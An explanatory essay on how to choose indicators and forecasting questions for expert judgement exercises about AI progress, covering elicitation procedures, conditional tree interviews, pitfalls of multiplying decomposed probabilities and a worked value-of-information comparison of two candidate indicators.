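# Choosing indicators and questions for expert judgement on AI progress

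## What an expert judgement exercise is and what its designers decide

An expert judgement exercise is a planned procedure for collecting estimates of uncertain quantities or events from people who know the subject, and combining them into a form decision-makers can use. Specialists call this structured expert judgement, and they use "elicitation" to mean obtaining an estimate, with its uncertainty, from an expert. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) trace the first attempt at a standard procedure to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The commission documented how it had questioned its experts, opened the record to scientific review, and found that the experts disagreed widely. Ecologists, volcanologists and public health planners later adopted the methods, as did people who try to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

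### Why ask experts, and how this differs from a poll

People usually turn to expert judgement when data is thin. Colson and Cooke rule it out for questions anyone can look up, such as the speed of light, and for questions on which nobody has expertise, such as the behaviour of a god. It is best suited to questions in between, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans, which scientists could measure in theory but not in practice. Future AI progress fits this description fairly well, because no one can test the systems of 2030 but researchers have plenty of related measurements. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in a chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, that even for today's systems the direct test results are scattered, mostly cover narrow tasks, and do not combine into anything policy makers can readily use.

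Colson and Cooke also pass on a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Much of AI's future depends on such behaviour, including how much companies invest, what governments forbid and whether office workers use the tools. Someone who understands how models learn may have no special insight into these things.

An opinion poll measures what a population thinks, and respondents can hardly be wrong about their own opinions. A structured exercise uses opinions only to estimate facts. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, note that structured procedures confine experts to questions of fact, answered in numbers and probabilities, because decision-makers will often treat the answers like data. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI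 Panel*, contrast their own survey with one by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which asked people for opinions about AI's impact over the next twenty years without tying the answers to measurable outcomes. Their surveys also take longer, with the median expert spending 44 minutes on each, whereas Pew aims for ten to fifteen.

### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a research funder wants to know when AI will be able to do the work of a research mathematician. This is the target question, the large question the exercise is meant to inform. It is too vague to settle, and may be too distant to check soon.

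An indicator is an observable event or quantity whose value should change one's estimate on the target question. An example is the best score of any AI model on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test) with problems that might occupy a doctoral student in mathematics for days. Designers operationalise an indicator by turning it into a forecasting question with exact terms, a date and a way to settle it. Murphy and colleagues asked for the highest percentage accuracy that an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by certain dates, including 2030. Resolving such a question means settling it by a stated source and rule. The rule has to cover details such as whether a company's own report of its score counts.

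For a quantity like this one, a quantile forecast shows how unsure the expert is, which a single best guess does not. Suppose an expert gives 60%, 75% and 88% as her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. She sees a one in four chance that the best score will fall below 60%, an even chance that it will exceed 75%, and a one in four chance that it will exceed 88%. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' actual panel also expected 75% by 2030. Models had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to a review of AI forecasts that the writer Benjamin Todd published the following month.

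A scoring rule is a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. The best-known one, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, suits questions with a yes or no answer, so take a simpler version of the example: will any AI model score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030? Write the outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

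Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the figure.)

| Forecast of "yes" | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the best score is 94%, the answer is yes. The forecaster who gave 80% then gets a score of 0.04, and the one who gave 30% gets 0.49. One question is weak evidence of skill, because the second forecaster may have been unlucky, so organisers average each forecaster's scores over many questions.

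Squaring the error gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is 70% but considers announcing 90% to look decisive. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. For any belief p and report r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², and the second term is zero only when the report equals the belief. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. Murphy and colleagues award prizes by proper scoring rules, which gives panellists who want the money a reason to be candid. Quantile forecasts need a different formula, which penalises the distance between each stated quantile and the outcome.

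### Four established procedures

Hemming and colleagues observe that one person will sometimes outperform a group, but that organisers can rarely identify that person beforehand. Nearly every procedure must therefore combine several answers into one. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A formula can pool the experts' separate answers, or the experts can talk until they agree on one answer.

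Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for military forecasting, keeps the experts apart. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a procedure in which experts answer a questionnaire, and the organisers send back a summary of the group's answers without names, then ask again. After the last round, the organisers take a statistic, such as the median, as the group's answer. Opinions usually converge from round to round, though they can converge on a wrong number. Delphi is now used most in medicine, and *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes its aim as group consensus that can serve as a form of evidence.

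Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts answer these alongside the questions of interest, typically giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. They get more weight in the final combination if their ranges contain the true answer roughly as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. In an exercise on AI, a seed question might concern the score of a model whose results are due out next month.

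The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts research the questions, answer privately, compare their answers, and discuss the differences with a facilitator. They then answer privately again, and the organisers combine these second answers by formula. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for four things about each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 76 people and 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and turtle strandings, and scored the answers once the data came in. The pooled group estimates almost always scored better than the individual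 estimates.

The Sheffield framework relies most on conversation. About four to eight experts review a dossier of evidence, write down their own judgements in private, and then reveal and debate them. They must finally agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them, though their own views may still differ. O'Hagan reports that in his experience no group has failed to reach this agreement.

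O'Hagan, who helped develop the Sheffield framework, does not call it the most accurate. He argues that nobody knows which framework is, because a fair trial would need large numbers of genuine experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, to answer questions whose answers later became known. The studies that favour Cooke's weighting come closest to such a trial, but they test it on further seed questions rather than on the questions of interest.

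### Three kinds of exercise on AI progress

Exercises on AI use parts of these procedures but do not follow any of them closely. In one kind, researchers interview experts at length and use the interviews to build scenarios describing several ways the technology might develop. The OECD did this for its scenarios of AI progress. Interviews suit an early stage, when the organisers do not yet know which quantities matter.

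A second kind of exercise puts forecasting questions to the same panel repeatedly. The main current example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy had completed at least one of its first three surveys, as had 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and panellists write a rationale for each estimate. When no outside source can settle a question, the organisers ask for a metaprediction, a forecast of what the panel itself will say later, such as whether the average panellist in 2030 will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid.

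In small teams of forecasters, the people who choose the questions also answer them, often with a quantitative model. The AI Futures Project, for example, published an update of its model in December 2025 with four named authors. The team adopted a demanding target, AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and its authors checked. A small team can change its approach quickly, but it has fewer outsiders to tell it that a term is unclear.

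### The decisions, in order

Designers of all these exercises make much the same choices before anyone gives an estimate, starting with the target question. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI of broadly human ability. The choice of definition can affect the estimates more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

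Designers next choose the indicators, which can change the impression a report gives even when the experts' beliefs stay the same. The panel of Murphy and colleagues expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but expected generative AI to assist with only 18% of US work hours by the same year. A report built on the first question alone would suggest machines close to expert level, while one built on the second would suggest slow adoption in offices.

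The designers then choose a measure for each indicator, and the obvious one may not be the best. O'Hagan ran an exercise for the UK Department of Health, which wanted to know how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. He asked the experts to judge only the percentage change in the rate per thousand people, because he could take the starting rate and the future population from existing statistics.

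Wording determines whether experts all answer the same question. In one OECD study, Baret and colleagues asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in a test of adult skills, given a year of development and a million dollars. Some experts pictured a system built for those particular questions, while others pictured one with the broad ability that the questions sampled. Their ratings therefore differed partly because they understood the task differently.

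Along with a question's wording, designers choose the background information and the answer format. For the question on work hours, Murphy and colleagues showed panellists a current level of 2%. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Every panellist saw the lower figure before answering, but nobody can say how much it reduced the forecasts.

Then the designers decide whom to ask and by what procedure. The choice of group can affect the forecast. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. Within a group, people who reply may also differ from those who don't. In the panel's first survey, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues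 reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed, which suggests that this difference had little effect. Recruitment can also limit the choice of procedure. Baret and colleagues approached 170 experienced computer scientists for a long survey, and 18 completed it. In their smaller studies they used a modified Delphi, with a survey, a three-hour online meeting and an invitation to revise. Experts said in the meetings how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey to change them.

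The designers also decide how to combine the forecasters' answers, and they should choose the rule before they see any answers. If three forecasters give 90%, 80% and 10% on the FrontierMath question, the mean is 60% and the median is 80%. Cooke's weights could produce almost any figure between 10% and 90%, depending on who did well on the seed questions.

The last decision is how to test the draft questions. Jiang and colleagues advise having two independent specialists read every question for clarity, and giving the experts a practice question first, such as tomorrow's noon temperature. Even careful designers can miss an unclear question. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about the use of AI in school lessons from their analysis because too many panellists had misread it.

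## Finding candidate indicators by questioning experts

A team has to decide what its indicators should indicate before it asks anyone for them. For the research funder in the earlier example, the work of a research mathematician could mean proving theorems that other people have posed or choosing problems that deserve years of effort, and an expert may expect AI to do one much earlier than the other. The funder can narrow the question by starting from the decision it has to make. If that decision is how many doctoral places to fund, it might ask whether AI systems will produce most newly published theorems without human guidance by 2035.

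A target question needs a short definition, but not the exact rules of a question that organisers will later score. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They advise interviewers to keep such a definition ready for experts who ask. The other experts can use a common-sense understanding of the outcome, because the interviewer wants signs of the outcome rather than a polished forecast.

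Methods of questioning experts leave the choice of target to the team. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to find early warning signs of AI progress, but acknowledge that it only works once somebody has picked an event to worry about. They suggest that people affected by the technology could help pick it. They also expect experts to reach firmer conclusions about narrow applications that are close to use than about broad questions, such as when AI will automate a large share of jobs, even though the broad questions may matter more to society.

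### From one large question to a cluster of small ones

Scenario planners describe several futures in detail but usually don't say how likely each one is. Forecasters give probabilities, but only for narrow events. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed combining the two approaches by using question clusters. A cluster is a set of short-term questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities, and whose answers together suggest which long-term scenario is coming about.

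Scoblic and Tetlock give an example with four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse. For the triumph scenario, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when China's global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If forecasters raised the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10% to 20%, that would matter to the US Navy, but it wouldn't be enough reason to change one's view of 2050. A shift in the same direction on every question would be a better reason. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore want the questions in a cluster to differ from one another, and they point out that questions that could disprove a scenario are often the most informative.

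The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simple version on its forecasting site, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, began with three scenarios for 2025 that differed in the level of tension between the United States and China and in the fortunes of the AI industry. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising US-China tension, and chose measurable quantities for each predictor. Then they asked about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict those quantities, and compared the predictions with a projection of past data:

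trend departure = gap between crowd forecast and projection ÷ the projection's 95% confidence interval

The crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval of $156 billion gives a trend departure of 0.9. Three other measures of tension (visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace) had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0. The average for the predictor was 0.6. It would have been 0.8 if the team had given trade half of the total weight and the flights a tenth.

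The exercise also exposed a weakness in the choice of predictors. The forecasts favoured two of the three scenarios, but both included rising tension and rising defence spending on AI, so questions about these could not distinguish between them. Only commercial spending on AI research moved in opposite directions in the two scenarios, and the crowd's forecast for it departed from the trend by just 0.2. A team can catch this problem before asking any forecasters by writing down the answer each scenario implies for each question and checking where the answers differ.

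Page and colleagues declined to combine the predictors into one number for each scenario because each added layer of weighting would add error. Foretell later passed to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where its staff made the approach a standard procedure, described in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022). They start with a strategic question and list its drivers, the things that directly influence the answer. They divide large drivers into sub-drivers and look for signals, which are specific events or measurements that show how a driver is changing. They then turn each signal into one or more forecasting questions.

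For the funder's question about mathematics, one driver might be what AI systems can do unaided, and another might be whether mathematicians accept the results. A signal of acceptance could be the number of leading journals that publish papers with no human author. An expert thinking only about capability would probably never mention that signal, so it helps to list the drivers before the interviews start.

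The programme has since closed. According to its archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors published 409 questions and scored forecasts on 298 of them. Those scores measure how well forecasters answered the small questions, but not whether the staff had broken the large questions into the right parts.

Interviews can also show a team what experts disagree about. For a study of relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 policy makers and experts, then compared those who expected the relationship to improve with those who expected it to stay the same or worsen. The two groups disagreed on some forecasts. The optimists expected higher revenue for large technology companies, for example, while nearly 400 outside forecasters sided with the pessimists. The groups also disagreed about the effect of a stronger US technology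 sector, which nearly half of the optimists and none of the pessimists thought would improve the relationship. An outside forecast of the sector's strength would not settle that disagreement, so a team should ask each expert both what they expect an indicator to do and what they would conclude from it.

### Maps of which advances depend on which

The questions in a cluster are treated as separate items, but some advances in AI may make others possible, and an advance that makes many others possible deserves attention early. Cremer and Whittlestone call such advances canaries, after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air. In their method, experts name milestones on the way to some event and draw a map with arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. They then look for milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the only route to something important.

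Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts where current AI falls short, and this applies to almost any interview. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, so asking them for milestones on that route invites speculation. But they know a great deal about where today's methods fail, because they work with those methods every day. Psychologists can say which human abilities machines still lack. The organisers can then restate each failure as a milestone, which is reached when the failure disappears. Cremer and Whittlestone would follow a small number of interviews with a survey of a much larger group, to check which milestones are widely accepted.

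They sketch how this might work for election manipulation. The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns and know what currently limits their influence on voters. Suppose they say that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language ability would then be the bottleneck, so the organisers would bring together language-processing researchers and specialists in how children and animals develop language skills. This second group would draw the map and vote on any arrows they could not agree about.

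For a map of progress towards AI with the abilities of an average adult, Cremer and Whittlestone used 25 expert interviews from an earlier study, which had asked about the main limitations of machine learning. The experts supplied the limitations, but the two authors drew all the arrows themselves, and they describe the map as an illustration. It gave them three canaries:

- Representations that keep separate features of an input separate, so that a system can reuse them in new combinations. On the map this leads to grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities.
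- Flexible memory, which leads to learning continually from new data.
- The ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

Later events suggest how hard these signs are to use. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD's scenarios paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that researchers still disagree about whether such systems reason with abstract concepts or mostly recombine what they have memorised. So mathematical ability arrived while people were still arguing about whether the supposed warning sign had appeared. Even a milestone with a sensible place on the map is of little use as an indicator if nobody can tell when a system has reached it. Flexible memory has held up better as a separate item, since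 the same paper lists continual learning among the main weaknesses of AI as of October 2025.

Cremer and Whittlestone raise other problems themselves. New research may add arrows to the map and turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. A canary may come so soon before the event that nobody has time to act. A good map of the capabilities AI still lacks could help developers build them. Cremer and Whittlestone would still rather monitor a few false alarms than miss a real warning, so they favour a low threshold for listing a milestone.

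### When breaking up a question helps and when it misleads

So far, the parts have only served as a list of things to watch. For some questions, it also works to ask for a number for each part and multiply the numbers to answer the target question. For example, few people could directly estimate how many sheets of paper a country's schools use in a year, but most can make a fair guess at the number of pupils and the number of sheets per pupil.

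MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected multiplication to help only with quantities that, like this one, are both extreme and very uncertain. They reanalysed two published studies and found that it improved accuracy on nine such problems, but not on six whose answers were less extreme and uncertain. It again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities in their new experiments, which used 280 people and ten problems.

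Multiplication works best when errors cancel, with one part too high and another too low. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. Someone who overestimates each of three parts by 50% will get a total more than three times the true value.

The chance that an event will happen is a different kind of estimate from the number of sheets of paper, and there the case for multiplying is poorer. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review posted on an online forum, cites essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen, who both argue that the practice reliably makes events look less likely than they are. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that an outcome requires six steps and an expert gives each an 80% chance:

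0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

The chance that every step in a sequence happens is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Multiplying the steps' separate chances is correct if the steps are independent, like six throws of a die, and it can make an outcome look unlikely even when an expert finds every step likely. Steps in AI progress are rarely independent, because the same things (money, computing power, a training method that keeps working) help with all of them.

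Suppose there is a 75% chance that current training methods keep improving. If they do, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 35% chance. Judged alone, each step still has an 80% chance, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But each success is also evidence that the methods are still improving, which raises the chance that the next step succeeds.

| Step | Chance judged alone | Chance if all earlier steps have succeeded |
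|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | 80% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | 80% | 95% |
| Product | 26% | 55% |

The expert's beliefs are the same in both columns, and the true answer is 55%. The number of steps can also distort the result. If the organisers split one 80% step into two, each half should get about 89%, but an expert who thinks of 80% as "likely" may give 80% to both, and their product drops to 64%. With enough steps, almost any outcome can look improbable. The product will also be too low if some steps are not necessary, because it then covers only one of the routes to the outcome.

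A team can guard against these errors by asking the expert to estimate each step assuming the earlier steps have happened, and to estimate the outcome directly as well. If the product of an expert's step estimates is 26% and her direct estimate is 55%, the interviewer should ask her about the difference before accepting either figure. Or the team can skip the multiplication and keep the steps as candidate indicators.

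### A conditional tree interview, minute by minute

A conditional tree starts with the expert's probability for the target outcome. The interviewer then adds events at successive dates and asks how that probability would change if each one happened. The tree needs little multiplication because the expert re-estimates the target probability after each event. McCaslin and colleagues used the technique with 21 experts and three superforecasters in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

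McCaslin and colleagues wanted to include people who expected advanced AI within 30 years and people who expected it later, and within each group, people who put the risk of extinction above and below 10%. But they found their experts through recommendations from funders and contacts, which produced a lopsided sample. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. In an earlier forecasting tournament on such risks, the median expert had said 3%. The team added the three superforecasters, all below 10%, so that less worried people had some representation. They say they did not need a representative sample to try out a procedure. A team that plans to use the answers has more reason to worry about the imbalance, since it may get many alarming signs and few reassuring ones.

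The team later published a script for others to use, with a target time for each stage that adds up to an hour.

| Minutes | What the interviewer does |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Explains the tree with a diagram, promises confidentiality, mentions any prize and asks permission to record |
| 5–10 | Asks for the probability of the outcome, then for the main forces behind it and, if the dates are flexible, for suitable ones |
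| 10–25 | Builds the first event: brainstorming, choosing, estimating, adding detail |
| 25–40 | Repeats this for an event at a later date |
| 40–55 | Repeats it for a third event |
| 55–60 | Asks who has influenced the expert, and whom the expert disagrees with but respects |

If an expert answers the funder's question by giving a 30% chance that AI will produce most new theorems unaided by 2035, the interviewer writes this down without probing her reasons. Some experts resist giving a number, and the script suggests telling them that a rough one will do. It also warns against conditional numbers, such as the probability "if we do nothing", because the baseline has to take everything into account, including the chance that somebody does something.

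About ten minutes in, the interviewer asks what could happen by 2028 that would most raise the expert's estimate of 30%. The expert must think the event is at least 10% likely. She brainstorms for five to ten minutes while the interviewer takes notes and leaves silences for her to fill. The interviewer then reads the ideas back and asks her to pick the best, or to combine several with "and" or "or". Suppose she picks "a leading journal publishes a paper whose problem an AI system both chose and solved". She says her estimate would rise from 30% to 50% if this happened. In the remaining time she adds detail, such as which journals would count and how to establish that no human had suggested the problem. The interviewer draws the event and the new estimate on a shared screen, then moves on to a later date.

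Participants could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A separate team used notes from the 24 interviews to write 75 forecasting questions. A group of superforecasters later found the near-term questions far more informative than popular questions from forecasting sites.

The interviews also produced a larger share of questions about concrete harms from AI (about 20%, compared with 7% from the forecasting sites) and about alignment, or whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (20%, compared with 12%). This gap may partly reflect whom the team interviewed, because people who already fear AI will tend to think of harms.

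McCaslin and colleagues report that fixing the dates for the three events in advance made some interviews less useful. They had chosen 2030, 2050 and 2070 to match an earlier tournament, but many of their experts expected the decisive developments much sooner and had little to say about 2070. The team soon began asking each expert to propose dates.

The experts also tended to name dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier ones that would shift their views less. The team suspects that its own technique encouraged this, which is plausible because the interviewer asked for events that would raise the estimate "a lot". The freedom to combine ideas may also have contributed. Ten of the 25 alignment questions joined two themes in a way that the comparison questions did not, and eight of those ten used "and", which can only lower an event's probability or leave it unchanged. The 10% minimum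 also allowed very unlikely events, because an expert could apply it on the assumption that the earlier events in the tree had happened, and three successive events at 10% each have a joint probability of one in a thousand.

The third fault was an omission. The interviewers asked how an event would change the expert's estimate, but not how likely the event was. The missing number affects what the expert should conclude if the event does not happen, because her estimates have to satisfy

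P(target) = P(event) × P(target if event) + P(no event) × P(target if no event)

The mathematics expert's estimate rose from 30% to 50% when she assumed the journal paper would appear by 2028. If she thinks the paper has a 20% chance of appearing by then, its absence should lower her estimate only slightly, to 25%. If she gives it a 50% chance, its absence should lower her estimate to 10%, and the funder would learn a lot from two years without the paper. She cannot consistently give it more than a 60% chance, because her estimate without the paper would then have to be negative. An interviewer who hears 70% has found a contradiction and can resolve it with her during the interview. The published script now includes the question of how likely the event is.

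The interviewers often ran out of time, and they dropped one exercise, in which experts ranked each other's events, because it took too long. A few experts, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and the writing team sometimes could not understand their answers. The authors think a team could save 10 to 15 minutes by leaving out the third event. They also wonder whether 10% was too low a minimum, and whether starting at the latest date and working backwards would have produced different ideas, but they have not tested either change.

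### What the OECD asked its nine experts

The interviews for the OECD's scenarios were much more open. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics from four continents, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked each specialist eight questions, which fall into five groups by the kind of information they elicit.

| What the questions draw out | The questions, in paraphrase |
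|---|---|
| Uncertainties | What are you most unsure about regarding the best AI systems of 2030? Will different abilities improve together or at different speeds, and why? |
| Peak performance | What is the highest level that systems will reliably reach in each ability by 2030? How capable will the most general single system, or network of systems, be? How much human involvement will this performance need? |
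| Failures | What will the best systems still be unable to do reliably in 2030? |
| Evidence | What evidence supports the levels you have described, and what evidence counts against them? |
| Timing | When, if ever, will AI surpass people at most relevant abilities with little or no human input? |

The question about failures complements the one about peak performance, because people describing the best a technology could do may forget its limits unless someone asks. The OECD's experts expected fast progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks, and slower progress in robotics, long-range planning and work that depends on social understanding. Each of these areas is a place to look for an indicator. When asked about human involvement, the experts replied that the amount is partly a design choice, so it could differ a great deal between two futures with equally capable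 machines. A question about capability alone would probably not have drawn out this answer.

Asking for evidence on both sides is also good practice, because it makes experts consider how they might be wrong. But it only covers evidence that already exists. In their eight questions, the interviewers never asked what experts would expect to see in 2027 if progress were speeding up, or what would change their minds. Hobbs and colleagues put the best score on FrontierMath at 20% in 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%. If the interviewers had asked what such a jump would mean, the OECD would now know whether its experts see it as a sign of general acceleration or only of progress in mathematics, which they had expected to be fast anyway.

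The interviews also produced no usable probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assigned none to their four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and concluded that the evidence could not exclude any of them. A wider group of OECD experts later reviewed the scenarios. The published summary describes disagreements among these experts but doesn't give the number on each side or how confident they were. Of two experts who both call a plateau plausible, one might put its chance at 5% and the other at 45%.

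The wording of the questions and the choice of experts also limit the results. Experts had to decide for themselves what "reliably" meant and which abilities were "relevant". The questions cover what systems will be able to do, not whether companies will buy them or governments will permit them. The OECD describes the scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments. To use them that way, governments will need observable signs that distinguish one scenario from another, and finding those signs will require questioning experts again.

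### Questions for a first round of interviews

A team could combine the OECD's open-ended approach with the probabilities used in a conditional tree. The questions below should fit into an hour if the interviewer asks questions 4 to 7 about only two events. The 20% minimum in question 4 is meant to discourage dramatic answers, but the figure is a guess, so a team should try it on a few people first.

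| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Where do today's AI systems fail in the work you know best? | Keeps the expert on familiar ground. Each failure is a possible milestone. |
| 2. All things considered, how likely is the target outcome by the target date? | Gives a baseline, before discussion of particular events can influence it. |
| 3. By when would you expect to see the first real sign, either way? | Lets the expert set the dates. |
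| 4. What could happen by then, with at least a 20% chance, that would raise your estimate the most? What would lower it the most? | Finds candidates in both directions, and discourages unlikely ones. |
| 5. How likely is that event by that date? | Supplies the number that the conditional tree interviews left out. |
| 6. What would your estimate be if it happened, and what if the date passed without it? | Shows how much the event matters, and lets the interviewer check that the numbers are consistent. |
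| 7. How could it happen without bringing the target any closer? | Exposes false alarms, such as a high test score from a system that had seen the answers. |
| 8. Who disagrees with you but has your respect, and what would they watch instead? | Finds the next person to interview, and helps to correct a one-sided sample. |

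## Measuring how much an indicator would tell you

Interviews produce more candidate indicators than a panel has time to forecast, so a team has to rank them. It can rank them by value of information (VOI), which is the amount a forecaster expects her belief about the target question to change when she learns the answer to the indicator question. VOI is low for poor indicators, such as a spectacular event that almost certainly won't happen or an event with even odds that has no bearing on the target.

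### The formula

Call the target U and the indicator c. The forecaster's current probability for the target is P(U). It would become P(U if c) if the indicator event happened, and P(U if not c) if the date passed without it. McCaslin and colleagues measure the distance between an old and a new probability with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistic for how much two probability distributions differ:

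D(new, old) = new × log₂(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log₂((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The divergence is zero when the probability stays the same, and it grows faster than the change in probability. A move from 10% to 80% is seven times as large as a move from 10% to 20%, but its divergence is about thirty times as large. A change near 0% or 100% also produces a larger divergence than a change of the same size near 50%.

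The value of information is the average of the two possible divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

The first half of the sum covers the case where the event happens, and the second half covers the case where it doesn't. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The total, the VOI, is also how much she expects that score to improve if she learns the answer to c before forecasting U.

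The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Few people have a feel for hundredths of a bit, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by the most it could be, which is the value of an indicator that settled the target completely. That maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is now:

H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

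The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. Dividing also makes it possible to compare people who start with very different probabilities. Someone who gives the target a 0.25% chance starts with only 0.025 bits of uncertainty, while someone who gives it 16.8% starts with 0.65 bits.

### Two indicators compared

Suppose a sceptical mathematician gives a 10% chance that AI will produce most new theorems unaided by 2035. The entropy of her forecast is 0.469 bits. The research funder has two candidate indicators for 2028. The first, from the earlier interview, is that a leading journal publishes a paper whose problem an AI system both chose and solved. The mathematician gives this a 30% chance and says it would raise her estimate for the target to 20%. The second is that a leading university closes its doctoral programme in pure mathematics because AI now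 does the work. She gives this a 1% chance, but it would raise her estimate to 80%.

The funder can work out what she would believe if each event failed to happen by rearranging the equation that checked the interview answers for consistency:

P(U if not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U if c)) ÷ P(not c)

| Step | Journal paper | Closed programme |
|---|---|---|
| P(U if not c) | (0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.057 | (0.10 − 0.01 × 0.80) ÷ 0.99 = 0.093 |
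| Divergence if c happens | 0.20 × log₂(0.20 ÷ 0.10) + 0.80 × log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = 0.0641 | 0.80 × log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.10) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20 ÷ 0.90) = 1.966 |
| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.057 × log₂(0.057 ÷ 0.10) + 0.943 × log₂(0.943 ÷ 0.90) = 0.017 | 0.093 × log₂(0.093 ÷ 0.10) + 0.907 × log₂(0.907 ÷ 0.90) = 0.0004 |
| VOI in bits | 0.30 × 0.0641 + 0.70 × 0.017 = 0.031 | 0.01 × 1.966 + 0.99 × 0.0004 = 0.020 |
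| Share of the maximum | 0.031 ÷ 0.469 = 6.7% | 0.020 ÷ 0.469 = 4.3% |

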